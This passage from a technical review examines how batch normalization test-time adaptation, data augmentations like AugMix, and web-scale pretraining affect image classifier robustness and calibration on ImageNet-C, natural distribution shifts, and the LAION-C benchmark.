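- Each set of test images has one corruption at one severity.
- The classes occur in equal numbers, and experimenters usually mix them within each batch.
- There are enough images for large batches, up to 50,000 per corruption and severity on ImageNet-C.
- Most of the corruptions affect the whole picture, not just one part of it.

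An unadapted network classifies each image separately, so the order and grouping of the images do not affect its average error.

### Mixing the corruptions

Schneider and colleagues tested the first feature by shuffling the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together. With one corruption at a time, adaptation lowered ResNet-50's classification error from 60.8% to 49.3%. On the shuffled images, it lowered the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. The networks with group normalization and with Fixup, which never use statistics from other images, had lower errors on the shuffled set, 57.3% and 56.8% respectively.

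For example, suppose that in the earlier channel, half of the batch has the corruption that halves the activations and adds 4, and the other half is clean. The mean over the whole batch is then 3.5 and the variance is 4.75, so a strong match gives 1.15 on a clean image and 1.61 on a corrupted one, when both should give 2. A single mean and variance cannot correct two different shifts, and they distort the clean images, which needed no correction.

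Mixing corruptions reduces the benefit of adaptation less on CIFAR-10-C. Su, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling Batch Normalization for Realistic Test-Time Adaptation*, tested a wide residual network at the highest severity with batches of 200. Adaptation lowered the error from 43.5% to 20.4% with one corruption at a time and to 33.8% with all 15 mixed, so about 42% of the gain remained. Schneider and colleagues mixed all five severities, not only the highest. Strongly corrupted images may differ from clean ones in a shared way that one set of statistics can partly correct, but the difference between the datasets could matter just as much.

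Mixing corruption types within a batch seems to hurt calibration less than accuracy. Nado and colleagues mixed 5 and then all 19 types of corruption in batches of 500. The benefit shrank, but calibration on both CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C was still better than with the stored statistics. This is consistent with the result for shuffled ImageNet-C, because a network can become less overconfident without making fewer mistakes.

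### Unbalanced and correlated classes

A batch with too many images of one class changes the statistics even when there is no corruption. Burns and Steinhardt give an example with two equally common classes and a single feature, which averages −2 in the first class and +2 in the second, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The classifier chooses by the sign and is wrong 2.3% of the time. If seven eighths of the test images belong to the first class, but the images within each class look the same as before, the overall mean falls from 0 to −1.5. Adaptation then adds 1.5 to every value to restore the mean to 0. This moves the first class's average from −2 to −0.5, so nearly a third of its images land above zero and are misclassified, and the overall error rises to 27%.

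Burns and Steinhardt saw the same effect on CIFAR-10-C. Accuracy after adaptation fell as they reduced the number of classes in the test set, to below 50% for a single class. Adapting the later layers caused the drop. When they left the statistics of the last 16 of the 37 normalization layers unchanged, accuracy stayed high even with one class. This makes sense if early layers respond to edges and colours and late layers respond to features of particular classes.

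*NOTE* (2022) describes the problem for images that arrive in a correlated order, such as the frames of a video. Averaging over a batch should cancel out what is peculiar to individual images, but if neighbouring images show the same thing, the average also contains information about the class, and subtracting it removes evidence the network needs. *NOTE* proposes correcting the stored statistics for each image using that image's own mean and variance, instead of replacing them with those of the batch.

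This can make adaptation worse than doing nothing. *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) compared methods in seven scenarios, including corrupted images, unequal class frequencies, images sorted by class and two video datasets. For three versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how they were trained, adapting the statistics lowered average accuracy across the seven scenarios from 52.1% to 49.3%, from 53.4% to 50.4% and from 47.7% to 41.1%. The batches had at most 64 images, so batch size may account for some of the loss.

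Methods that also change weights can fail more badly. Tent, for example, adapts the statistics and then adjusts the learned scale and offset of each normalization layer to make predictions on the current batch more certain. In the same comparison, its average accuracy was 38.4%, against 51.0% without adaptation. Boudiaf and colleagues also ran Tent at three learning rates on images sorted by class. Its predictions appeared to become more certain, as intended, but accuracy collapsed at two of the rates, and this failure could not be detected from the predictions without labels. Such failures are especially harmful to calibration because confidence rises while accuracy falls.

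Boudiaf and colleagues proposed an alternative, LAME, which adjusts only the network's output, so that images with similar features get similar predictions. It raised the average accuracy to 55.0%, with the gains coming mainly from scenarios where neighbouring images often share a class. But Su and colleagues found that, with shuffled batches of 200 from CIFAR-10-C, LAME raised the error from 43.5% to 64.5%. The ranking of these methods depends heavily on the order of the test images, and the standard benchmark uses only one kind of order.

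### Small batches

Su and colleagues also varied the batch size. The table gives the error on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, in per cent. The unadapted network's error is 43.5% in every row.

| Images per batch | Test statistics only | Blended statistics | Test statistics only, corruptions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 33.8 |
| 64 | 20.8 | 20.7 | 34.1 |
| 16 | 23.1 | 22.0 | 35.5 |
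| 4 | 31.6 | 26.8 | 40.7 |
| 2 | 38.6 | 32.2 | 45.1 |
| 1 | 89.8 | 37.5 | 89.8 |

With one image per batch and no blending, the network does no better than guessing, which would give 90% error. Normalization then subtracts the image's own mean from each channel, so the network loses track of how strongly the image activates that channel overall. Blending prevents this failure but removes much of the gain from adaptation. With two images per batch and mixed corruptions, adaptation is already worse than leaving the network unchanged.

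Adaptation is less reliable on ImageNet-C. At the highest severity, it lowered the error from 82.0% to 68.6% with 64 images per batch but raised it to 83.1% with four. SAR, a 2023 method that ignores unreliable images when it updates the network, had an error of 62.6% with batches of 16, compared with 70.8% for adapted statistics alone. SAR also failed with one image per batch, where its error was 99.2%.

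Su and colleagues argue that small batches fail mainly because they contain too few classes, so that the problem is the same as with unbalanced ones. A random batch of $n$ images from ten equally common classes contains $10(1 - 0.9^n)$ different classes on average. That is 8.1 for 16 images, 3.4 for four and 1.9 for two, and the error does rise most steeply where this number falls. (Their own formula gives 1.82 for two images, because it treats every way of dividing a batch among the classes as equally likely, which is not true of random draws.)

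Averaging the batch normalization statistics over successive batches lowered the error with one image at a time from 89.8% to 25.0% on CIFAR-10-C. But averaging adds both images and classes, so the improvement does not show whether the high error came from having too few images or too few classes. On ImageNet-C, adaptation still works with a batch of 64, which can contain at most 64 of the 1,000 classes. This suggests that the number of images matters in its own right.

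Nado and colleagues found that about 100 images were enough for calibration and that larger batches improved the Brier score only slightly. When they computed the statistics once, from the first batch of each corruption and severity, and reused them for all later batches, accuracy and calibration were only marginally worse. The statistics can therefore come from images other than the ones being classified, as long as they come from a good batch with the same corruption.

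### Corruptions that affect only part of the picture

Burns and Steinhardt tested the last feature by blacking out the edges of every image, leaving only the central quarter of its area. Adaptation lowered accuracy from 65.0% to 52.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.6% to 11.8% on TinyImageNet. The black border changes a channel's mean, and adaptation compensates by shifting and rescaling all the channel's activations, including those in the centre, which were already correct. This failure occurs even with balanced classes, large batches and the same border on every image.

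### When a camera sees one corruption for a long time

Schneider and colleagues argue that the usual practice of testing each image separately is unrealistic. A car that drives into a sandstorm takes thousands of pictures with the same corruption, and a medical scanner or a dirty camera on a production line may have the same fault for weeks. Separate testing ignores this information and so underestimates how well a system could perform. They recommend that researchers report results both with and without adaptation.

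This is a good defense of testing one corruption at a time. It is weaker for the other features, because the car's camera also photographs the same road and vehicles for minutes at a time. The corruption is then constant, as adaptation requires, but the classes are correlated, which can ruin adaptation. Dirt on the lens may also cover only one corner of the image. A production line or a hospital archive comes closer to the benchmark if the batches are varied and the proportion of defects or diseases is similar to that in the training data.

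A system could combine some of the remedies by collecting a varied batch at the start of a sandstorm, computing the statistics once and leaving the late layers unadapted. It would still have to detect when the storm ends, since statistics from a sandstorm are wrong for clear weather.

### Test structure and resemblance between transforms

Scores with adaptation and scores with AugMix can overstate robustness for different reasons. Shuffling ImageNet-C removes nearly all of the gain from adaptation but none of the gain from AugMix. Replacing the corruptions with the unfamiliar ones in ImageNet-C-bar removes 40% of AugMix's gain. Adaptation should lose less, because it takes its statistics from the new images. Burns and Steinhardt's account predicts that adaptation will work on any corruption, however unfamiliar, that changes texture or contrast evenly across the image. By the same reasoning,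 it should work less well on patterns that hide only parts of an image, such as the checkerboard in ImageNet-C-bar. The mCE of 51.0 for AugMix with adaptation may therefore overstate robustness for both reasons.

Mintun and colleagues found a connection between the two. They repeated their experiment on MSD, the distance from a corruption to the nearest sampled augmentation, without training on the augmentations. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10 with only the default augmentation and replaced its stored batch normalization statistics with those of images altered by one of the augmentation schemes. The weights stayed the same, and the network never used the statistics of the test images. MSD still correlated strongly with the error, though less strongly than when they trained on the augmentations.

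An augmentation can therefore help partly by changing the stored statistics. If a scheme overlays shifted copies of photographs, many of its training images are slightly blurred, and the stored averages move towards those of blurred images. When the test images have motion blur, the stored values are already closer to the right ones. This mild adaptation happens before the test, and it works for single images in any order. But it helps only with corruptions that the augmentations resemble, which is the dependence described in the overlap objection.

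The correlation compares only how the schemes rank, so it does not show how much of an augmentation's gain comes from the batch normalization statistics. For AugMix on ImageNet-C, the share may be small. In the results of Schneider and colleagues, AugMix still led by 11.2 points when both networks used the statistics of the test images. That change would have removed most of its advantage if the advantage came mostly from better stored statistics.

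## Evidence from naturally shifted images

A natural shift is a difference between training and test images that comes from how people collected them, for example with a different camera or in a different country or hospital. Gains on artificial corruptions carry over to some natural shifts, including real blur and drawings of familiar objects, but barely to others. Two large studies from 2020 reached opposite conclusions from such results. Both measured accuracy, so evidence about calibration has to come from other work.

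### Robustness beyond clean accuracy

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They count 78 models with ordinary training, 86 with a technique meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on much more data. (These groups add up to only 194.) The natural shifts came from five sources:

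| Test set | Images |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs from a repeat of ImageNet's collection procedure |
| ObjectNet | Objects in varied scenes, 113 classes shared with ImageNet |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 1,109 video frames in 30 broad classes |
| YTBB-Robust | 2,530 YouTube frames in 24 broad classes |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified |

Each video set provides two tests. One uses a single frame from each clip, and the other uses whichever neighbouring frame the model handles worst.

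To separate robustness from ordinary accuracy, Taori and colleagues fitted a trend to the 78 ordinary models that predicts accuracy on the shifted images from accuracy on the standard ones. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats that prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one, and $\beta$ is the trend. A second measure, relative robustness, compares a model $f'$ that uses a technique with the same model $f$ without it:

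$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

An invented example shows why both are necessary:

| Model | Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Trend predicts | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76 | 64 | 64 | 0 | |
| Trained for longer | 78 | 66 | 66 | 0 | 2 |
| Augmentation A | 77 | 67 | 65 | 2 | 3 |
| Augmentation B | 70 | 61 | 57 | 4 | −3 |

Longer training improves accuracy on the shifted images, but only as much as the gain in standard accuracy predicts. Augmentation B has the highest effective robustness but the lowest accuracy on the shifted images, because it lowers standard accuracy so much. Adversarially trained ResNet-50s showed a similar pattern on the worst frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, where their effective robustness averaged 4.3 points and their relative robustness averaged −8.5.

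On ImageNetV2, the trend explained almost all the variation between ordinary models ($r^2$ = 1.00 after rounding), and few robustness techniques did better than it predicted. Even the best model, a Noisy Student network that used 300 million extra images, only reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Taori and colleagues also checked whether models that were unusually robust to corruptions were unusually robust to natural shifts. The correlation was 0.24 for ImageNetV2 and −0.01 for ObjectNet, but 0.61 for single frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.52 for single frames from YTBB-Robust. They conclude that robustness to artificial changes is at most weakly predictive of robustness to natural ones, which fits the first two correlations but somewhat understates the last two.

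Some of their ResNet-50s trained directly on corruptions. On single frames from YTBB-Robust, several of these had positive scores on both measures, in percentage points:

| Training images include | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| Gaussian noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG compression | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Pixelation | 5.4 | 2.0 |
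| Greyscale | 6.9 | 1.8 |

The same networks did not do consistently well on the other natural shifts. Taori and colleagues do not settle on a reason. YouTube compresses its videos, so training on JPEG compression may have prepared the network for compression artifacts in the frames. However, YTBB-Robust is small and its classes match ImageNet's poorly, so its trend is noisier than the others ($r^2$ = 0.83).

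They also found that accuracy on brightened or Gaussian-blurred images predicts performance on new datasets better than accuracy on most other corruptions does. But training on brightness changes or Gaussian blur gave no substantial effective robustness on those datasets, so a corruption that helps predict performance is not necessarily useful as an augmentation.

### Renditions, shopfronts and real blur

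Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, argue that augmentation does help with natural shifts. They built four new test sets:

- ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's own collectors had asked for photographs only.
- Real Blurry Images has 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, in 100 ImageNet classes.
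- StreetView StoreFronts has shopfronts from 20 types of business. The training images come from North America in 2019, and each test set changes only the year, the camera or the country.
- DeepFashion Remixed has photographs of clothing, with changes in size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of the garment is hidden.

They tested far fewer models than Taori and colleagues, 18 in their fullest comparison on ImageNet-R, but many were versions of one ResNet-50 that differed mainly in training. They compared error on the shifted images with error on ordinary images of the same classes, rather than fitting a trend. The table gives error rates in per cent.

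| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C blurs | Real blur | Shopfronts, North America | Shopfronts, France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9 | 65 | 58.7 | 27.2 | 56.7 |
| Speckle noise | 62.1 | 62 | 56.9 | 28.5 | 57.4 |
| Style transfer | 58.5 | 61 | 56.7 | 29.9 | 59.3 |
| AugMix | 58.9 | 54 | 54.4 | 26.6 | 55.4 |
| DeepAugment | 57.8 | 55 | 54.2 | 30.5 | 59.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 53.2 | 45 | 51.7 | | |

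On ImageNet-R, DeepAugment with AugMix lowers the error by 10.7 points. Clean accuracy cannot explain this improvement, because the error on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes hardly changes (7.9% without the augmentations and 8.0% with them). Pretraining on about ten times as many labelled images lowers the ImageNet-R error by only 1.1 points.

The gap between shifted and ordinary error can be misleading in the same way as effective robustness. The adversarially trained model has the smallest gap of the ResNet-50s, 43.5 points compared with 56.0 for the ordinarily trained model, but it makes more errors than that model on both sets.

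The blur results are the most direct test of ImageNet-C because they compare artificial blurs with real ones. Every augmentation in the table that helps with the artificial blurs also helps with the real ones, and the augmentations rank in nearly the same order on both. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues take this as evidence that the benchmark reflects performance on real corruptions.

The gains on real blur are much smaller, though. AugMix lowers the error by 11 points on the artificial blurs and 4.3 on the real ones, so it retains about 39% of its gain. DeepAugment with AugMix retains about 35%. Pretraining on more images retains roughly 65%, lowering the two errors by 6 and 3.9 points. We would expect this pattern under the overlap objection if AugMix's displaced copies resemble ImageNet-C's blurs more than they resemble the blur in Flickr photographs. But the Flickr photographs may also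 be hard for reasons other than blur, which would shrink any gain from learning to handle blur. The smallest gains in the table are also uncertain, since a two-point difference on this test set is only 20 photographs.

Augmentation helps much less with the shopfronts. Error roughly doubles in France for every method. AugMix lowers the French error by 1.3 points, while DeepAugment raises it by 2.4. French shops differ in architecture and design, and distorting the training images does little to imitate those differences.

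On DeepFashion Remixed, AugMix raises mean average precision (a score for images with several labels) from 77.6 to 80.4 on ordinary test images and from 55.1 to 57.3 on shifted ones. The improvement on shifted images is no larger than on ordinary ones.

### How far the two studies disagree

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues present their results as a contradiction of Taori and colleagues. The disagreement about facts is smaller than that. A later version of the Taori paper includes ImageNet-R and gives DeepAugment with AugMix an effective robustness of 11.2 points there, which its text calls substantial. (Models trained on more data reached up to 29.1 points, but web collections can contain renditions, so these images may not have been new to them.)

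Most of the difference comes from the choice of test sets. ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet contain ordinary photographs, with no particular change in texture or sharpness. Batch normalization adaptation, which also mainly corrects texture and contrast, doesn't raise accuracy on ImageNetV2 either. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues cite an estimate that correcting for bias in how the ImageNetV2 photographs were selected reduces the drop in accuracy from 11–14 points to 3.6. If that estimate is right, much of the drop came from selection bias, which augmentation could not fix.

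In their summaries, Taori and colleagues conclude that a single corruption score does not predict robustness in general, while Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues conclude that augmentation can help on real images. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues' results on renditions support their own conclusion, but their results on shopfronts and clothing support Taori and colleagues' conclusion just as much.

### Perceptual similarity as an explanation

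Mintun and colleagues suggest why the results vary. Gains on artificial corruptions should carry over to real ones that are perceptually similar, meaning they affect a network's features in a similar way, but probably not to others. The two studies used different real and artificial images, so how similar the real images are to the artificial ones may differ too. They add that researchers could design better benchmarks by looking for artificial corruptions as close as possible to real ones.

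This fits the results on real blur and French shopfronts, but it is easy to call two things similar after seeing that one helps with the other. A proper test has to measure the distance first. That is difficult with the existing datasets, because the feature-space measure compares each image with its own altered version, and a blurry photograph from Flickr has no sharp original. One solution would be to photograph the same scenes twice, for example in clear weather and in fog. With $n$ such pairs, the position of the real corruption in feature space would be

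$$f_{\text{real}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\hat f(x_i^{\text{fog}}) - \hat f(x_i^{\text{clear}})\bigr]$$

where $\hat f$ gives the values in the network's last hidden layer. Researchers could then train one architecture with many augmentation schemes, such as the 512 from the CIFAR-10 experiment, and measure the distance from $f_{\text{real}}$ to the nearest augmentation in each. The explanation predicts lower error on the foggy photographs for closer schemes, even among networks with equal clean accuracy. Training on only the closest or only the farthest transforms would test cause more directly. Mintun and colleagues did not study real corruptions themselves, so in their paper the explanation is a conjecture.

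Medical images provide some indirect support. In Camelyon17, a network must find tumour tissue in microscope images from a hospital that contributed no training data. Hospitals stain tissue differently, so the colours change. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021), augmentation raised accuracy at the new hospital from 70.8% to 82.0%, the largest gain among the paper's three image classification datasets. The paper notes that the augmentation included random colour changes, which simulate the difference in staining.

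*Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) compares several general augmentations on Camelyon17 and on iWildCam, where a network identifies animals photographed by automatic cameras at new locations. RandAugment applies randomly chosen operations, including rotations and colour changes. The iWildCam score, macro F1, accounts for both missed animals and false identifications and weights rare and common species equally.

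| Training | iWildCam, known locations | iWildCam, new locations | Camelyon17, known hospitals | Camelyon17, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 46.5 | 30.2 | 89.3% | 65.2% |
| RandAugment | 48.9 | 33.3 | 94.9% | 75.3% |
| Mixup | 45.5 | 28.9 | 86.9% | 69.4% |
| CutMix | 45.2 | 28.4 | 84.7% | 60.9% |

RandAugment helps much more at the new hospital than at the new camera locations, although the two scores are not on the same scale. Colour changes designed to imitate staining raise accuracy at the new hospital to 90.5%. Mixup, which did well on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar, slightly lowers the score at new camera locations. Its 4.2-point gain at the new hospital is uncertain because each figure has a reported uncertainty of more than two points.

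*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) offers a different explanation, attributing robustness to augmentations that produce many images close to the originals, whatever the test corruption looks like. The paper compares AugMix, PixMix, DeepAugment and other methods on corrupted images and on shifts between photographs, drawings and product pictures. Methods that produce some images near the originals outperformed ordinary training overall, while a style-transfer method that produces none gave no gain. The style-transfer result seems to conflict with results on ImageNet-R, where style transfer lowered the error by 5.4 points, though the implementations may differ. Testing on a severe corruption, far from any clean photograph, could distinguish the two explanations. Augmentations close to the corruption should help most if similarity to the corruption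 explains robustness, whereas augmentations close to the originals should help most if the 2025 paper is right.

### Calibration on shifted images

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, measured both accuracy and ECE on a much wider range of shifts. They fine-tuned nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet (continued training them on new tasks), which produced more than 31,000 networks. They formed 172 pairs from 36 datasets, training on one dataset in each pair and testing on the other, which had the same classes. The tasks include wildlife cameras, tissue samples, satellite images, car interiors and drawings. They also applied 17 types of artificial corruption to the ordinary test images.

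They fine-tuned networks with AugMix, with RandAugment and with neither. On average, the two augmentations increased accuracy on ordinary, corrupted and naturally shifted images, especially the shifted ones. The effect was generally larger when there were few training images, but it did not differ significantly between tasks. This is mildly surprising if similarity matters, since stained tissue and sketches should not be equally close to what AugMix produces. However, all the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which may already have provided some of the robustness that augmentation would otherwise add.

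Corrupted images were a poor substitute for naturally shifted images when measuring accuracy. Error on corrupted images had an average rank correlation of 0.44 with error on naturally shifted images, slightly lower than the 0.49 for error on ordinary images. Adjusting for error on ordinary images reduced the correlation for corrupted images to 0.01, so a network's error on corrupted images added almost nothing to what its ordinary accuracy already predicted.

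Of all the measures in the study, calibration transferred worst from ordinary images to shifted ones, so calibration on the usual test set was a poor predictor of calibration elsewhere. Calibration on corrupted images predicted calibration under natural shift considerably better, and calibration was the only measure for which testing on corruptions clearly helped. The best predictor was calibration on another naturally shifted dataset.

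High accuracy on ordinary images may hide a network's overconfidence, which becomes visible when the images are corrupted. If the network responds to unfamiliar images in a fairly general way, it should also be overconfident on naturally shifted images.

This correlation is encouraging for ImageNet-C as a test of calibration, but it is weaker evidence that the gains from augmentation carry over to naturally shifted images. It pools thousands of networks that differ in architecture, learning rate and fine-tuning method as well as augmentation. The correlation could therefore still be strong even if an augmentation that resembles the corruptions lowered the ECE on corrupted images but not on images from new cameras or hospitals. Wenzel and colleagues' conclusions about augmentation concern accuracy, so they do not settle whether this happens.

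The studies of images from different hospitals and wildlife cameras also don't show how augmentation affects calibration. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* compares the accuracy and F1 of models trained with and without augmentation, but not their calibration. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) studies calibration on iWildCam and Camelyon17, but trains on both without any augmentation.

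The accuracy results still limit how much augmentation could help calibration by reducing mistakes. Suppose the ordinary and AugMix networks for shopfronts are both perfectly calibrated in North America, and neither becomes less confident in France. The ordinary network's accuracy falls from 72.8% to 43.3%, so its confidence would exceed its accuracy by 29.5 points. The gap for AugMix would be 28.8 points. Almost any real improvement in calibration would therefore have to come from lower confidence on the French images.

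That makes shifts like this one unusually informative. On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix raises accuracy so much that its effect on confidence is hard to isolate. On French shopfronts, the network trained with AugMix is almost exactly as accurate as the ordinary network, so a much lower ECE would be good evidence that its confidence responds to unfamiliar images. The original shopfront data could be kept for only 30 days, so a new experiment would probably need another dataset.

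### Causes that natural shifts mix together

A change of location usually changes several things at once. A new wildlife camera may have a different lens and also photograph different vegetation and a different mixture of species. The change in mixture alone can worsen calibration. For example, a network might be 80% confident about every picture and right about 90% of deer and 60% of foxes. If two thirds of the animals are deer and the rest are foxes, its accuracy is 80% and its ECE is zero, but if only one third are deer, its accuracy falls to 70% and its ECE rises to 10 points. This happens without the pictures becoming blurrier or noisier, and an augmentation that left the network's accuracy on each species unchanged would not help.

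Reweighting the test images so that every location has the same proportion of each species would remove this effect, but it would not separate the effects of the lens from those of the vegetation. The shopfront and clothing datasets come closer to separating such effects by changing one recorded attribute at a time, but "country" still includes architecture, signs and street layout.

The models also differ in ways other than augmentation. Effective robustness adjusts for standard accuracy but not for architecture, training length or the source of the training images. Wenzel and colleagues warn that their networks were pretrained differently, sometimes with different data and augmentations, and that this probably affects results even after identical fine-tuning. Comparisons that start from one ResNet-50 avoid some but not all of these problems. For instance, DeepAugment adds two distorted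 copies of the training set to the original, so a network trains on three times as many images in each pass.

A cleaner experiment would train one architecture several times with and without each augmentation, from the same starting weights and for the same number of steps. It would then apply temperature scaling to each model using ordinary images, and measure accuracy and ECE on paired photographs that differ only in focus, weather or camera, and separately on photographs with new content.

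## Models trained on web images that may already contain the corruptions

Many recent vision models train on hundreds of millions of web images. Some of those images are blurred, noisy or heavily compressed, so a model can train on corruptions like those in ImageNet-C even if its developers add no augmentation. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests models on artificial distortions that should be rare online. Models score much lower on it than on ImageNet-C, but part of the difference comes from harder images. The best models still match or beat human participants, which is hard to explain by familiarity with the distortions alone.

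### Overlap without added augmentation

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is trained on images paired with the text that accompanied them online. It learns to give an image and its text similar features, so it can classify an image "zero-shot", without further training, by comparing the image's features with those of the class names. Researchers often study versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million such pairs, or on its larger successor, LAION-2B.

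Hendrycks and colleagues could keep AugMix's augmentations separate from the test corruptions by removing overlapping operations from a list. A web dataset has no such list, and nobody knows how many of its photographs are blurred by camera shake or were compressed several times. ImageNet's photographs also come from the web, but human annotators filtered them, so ImageNet differs from other web datasets in degree.

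Batch normalization adaptation did not help networks pretrained on Instagram images, which suggested that web images prepare a network for ImageNet-C. But one such network did nearly as well on ImageNet-C-bar as on ImageNet-C, even though ImageNet-C-bar's checkerboards and sine waves are probably rare on Instagram.

### The design of LAION-C

LAION-C applies six distortions at five intensities to 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs, for a total of 131,040 images:

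- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with another picture of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the image sideways and moves the colour channels apart.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as short, bent line segments.
- Geometric shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 circles, squares, stars and other figures.
- Stickers covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
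- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14 by 14 grid.

The photographs belong to 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, because people cannot reliably choose among ImageNet's 1,000. Li and colleagues set the intensities so that accuracy falls from nearly perfect to chance (6.25%). They tested 58 vision models, plus the multimodal models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on part of the set. They also tested 19 people, who each classified 600 images. Participants saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a class.

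### Evidence that ImageNet-C is familiar

Li and colleagues argue that ImageNet-C is closer than LAION-C to what web-trained models have seen. As part of their evidence, they searched LAION-400M for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related words, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and digital damage. This shows that such images exist in the training data, but not how common they are. Even a small share might matter, since Mintun and colleagues found that error on impulse noise stayed low until training included almost none of it. But the search covered only ImageNet-C's corruptions, so it can't show that LAION-C's are rarer online. Photo mosaics and glitch art are also established genres on the web, and the code for LAION-C's glitch distortion draws on a public program for making such effects.

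On a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, the better models reach a plateau, while their scores on LAION-C remain lower and further apart. This is evidence that the models have seen ImageNet-C's corruptions in training, but not proof, because a test can be easy for other reasons. ResNet-50s trained only on ImageNet also do worse on LAION-C. In the results of Mintun and colleagues, such a network gets about 42% of ImageNet-C right with 1,000 classes to choose from. The ResNet-50 tested on LAION-C gets only 19.9% right with 16 classes, although it has a newer training recipe. Web-scale training cannot explain this difference, because neither network had any. LAION-C is harder, and Li and colleagues chose its intensities to make it so.

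A fairer comparison would use two test sets that are equally hard for ImageNet-trained networks, as Mintun and colleagues did for ImageNet-C-bar. If training on web images helped much more on ImageNet-C than on the other set, exposure to its corruptions during training would be a good explanation.

The third argument uses the Fréchet distance (FID), which compares the features of two image collections by their means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$:

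$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

The distance from LAION is about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C. The features come from a CLIP-trained Vision Transformer, which makes the result partly circular. If web training made this encoder insensitive to blur, it gives blurred and sharp photographs similar features, so the distance is small. In that case, the distance measures the encoder's robustness, which the exposure account is supposed to explain.

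Li and colleagues also don't report the distance between LAION and undistorted ImageNet photographs. LAION contains advertisements, logos and drawings, so even clean photographs of ImageNet's classes must be some distance from it. Without that figure, we cannot tell how much of the 40 or the 70 comes from the distortions.

Like the distance between centres, FID barely changes when only a small share of the training images match the test corruption. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose the feature averages 0 for ordinary web images and 10 for blurred ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The FID between the web collection and an entirely blurred test set is 100 if the collection contains no blurred images and about 98 if 1% of its images are blurred, which in LAION-400M would be four million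 images. A nearest-sample measure like MSD would be better for detecting these rare matches.

### What fine-tuning and human scores add

To check that the distortions leave enough information to recognize the objects, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP-based Vision Transformer (ViT-H) on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over the five intensities.

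| Distortion | Best human | Best model without fine-tuning | ViT-H before fine-tuning | ViT-H after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 58.0 | 53.6 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 55.3 | 58.2 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 78.7 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 63.4 | 98.6 | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 40.4 | 81.0 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 35.7 | 53.4 | 24.6 | 67.4 |

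LAION-C is therefore mostly solvable, but not at every intensity. At the highest one, the fine-tuned model still gets only 47.7% of mosaics and 14.3% of sticker images right. (The starting scores for shapes and stickers are uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by intensity implies averages of about 12% and 45% for them.)

The 42-point gain on vertical lines is better evidence of unfamiliarity than low accuracy is, since it shows how much the model could still learn from direct exposure. If the same experiment on ImageNet-C showed that fine-tuning on its corruptions barely helped a web-trained model, that would suggest the model had little left to learn from them.

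The comparison with humans is harder to explain by exposure alone. Models scored higher than the best participant on four of the six distortions and came within half a point on a fifth distortion. If the distortions really are new to the models, this success must come from generalization. Li and colleagues find this reassuring because it means the models are not just improving on familiar kinds of damage.

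This does not mean that models see distorted objects as people do. At their highest intensities, shapes and stickers hide more than 90% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models use what is left of the background. They also compared which images people and models got wrong, using a score called error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often a person and a model are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is how often that would happen by chance. If each is right 60% of the time, chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so an observed agreement of 0.66 gives a $\kappa$ of about 0.29. The values for LAION-C lie between roughly 0.15 and 0.45, far from the maximum of 1. Each participant seems to have seen just two of the distortions, so the best human score on each distortion comes from only a handful of people.

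### Differences between models

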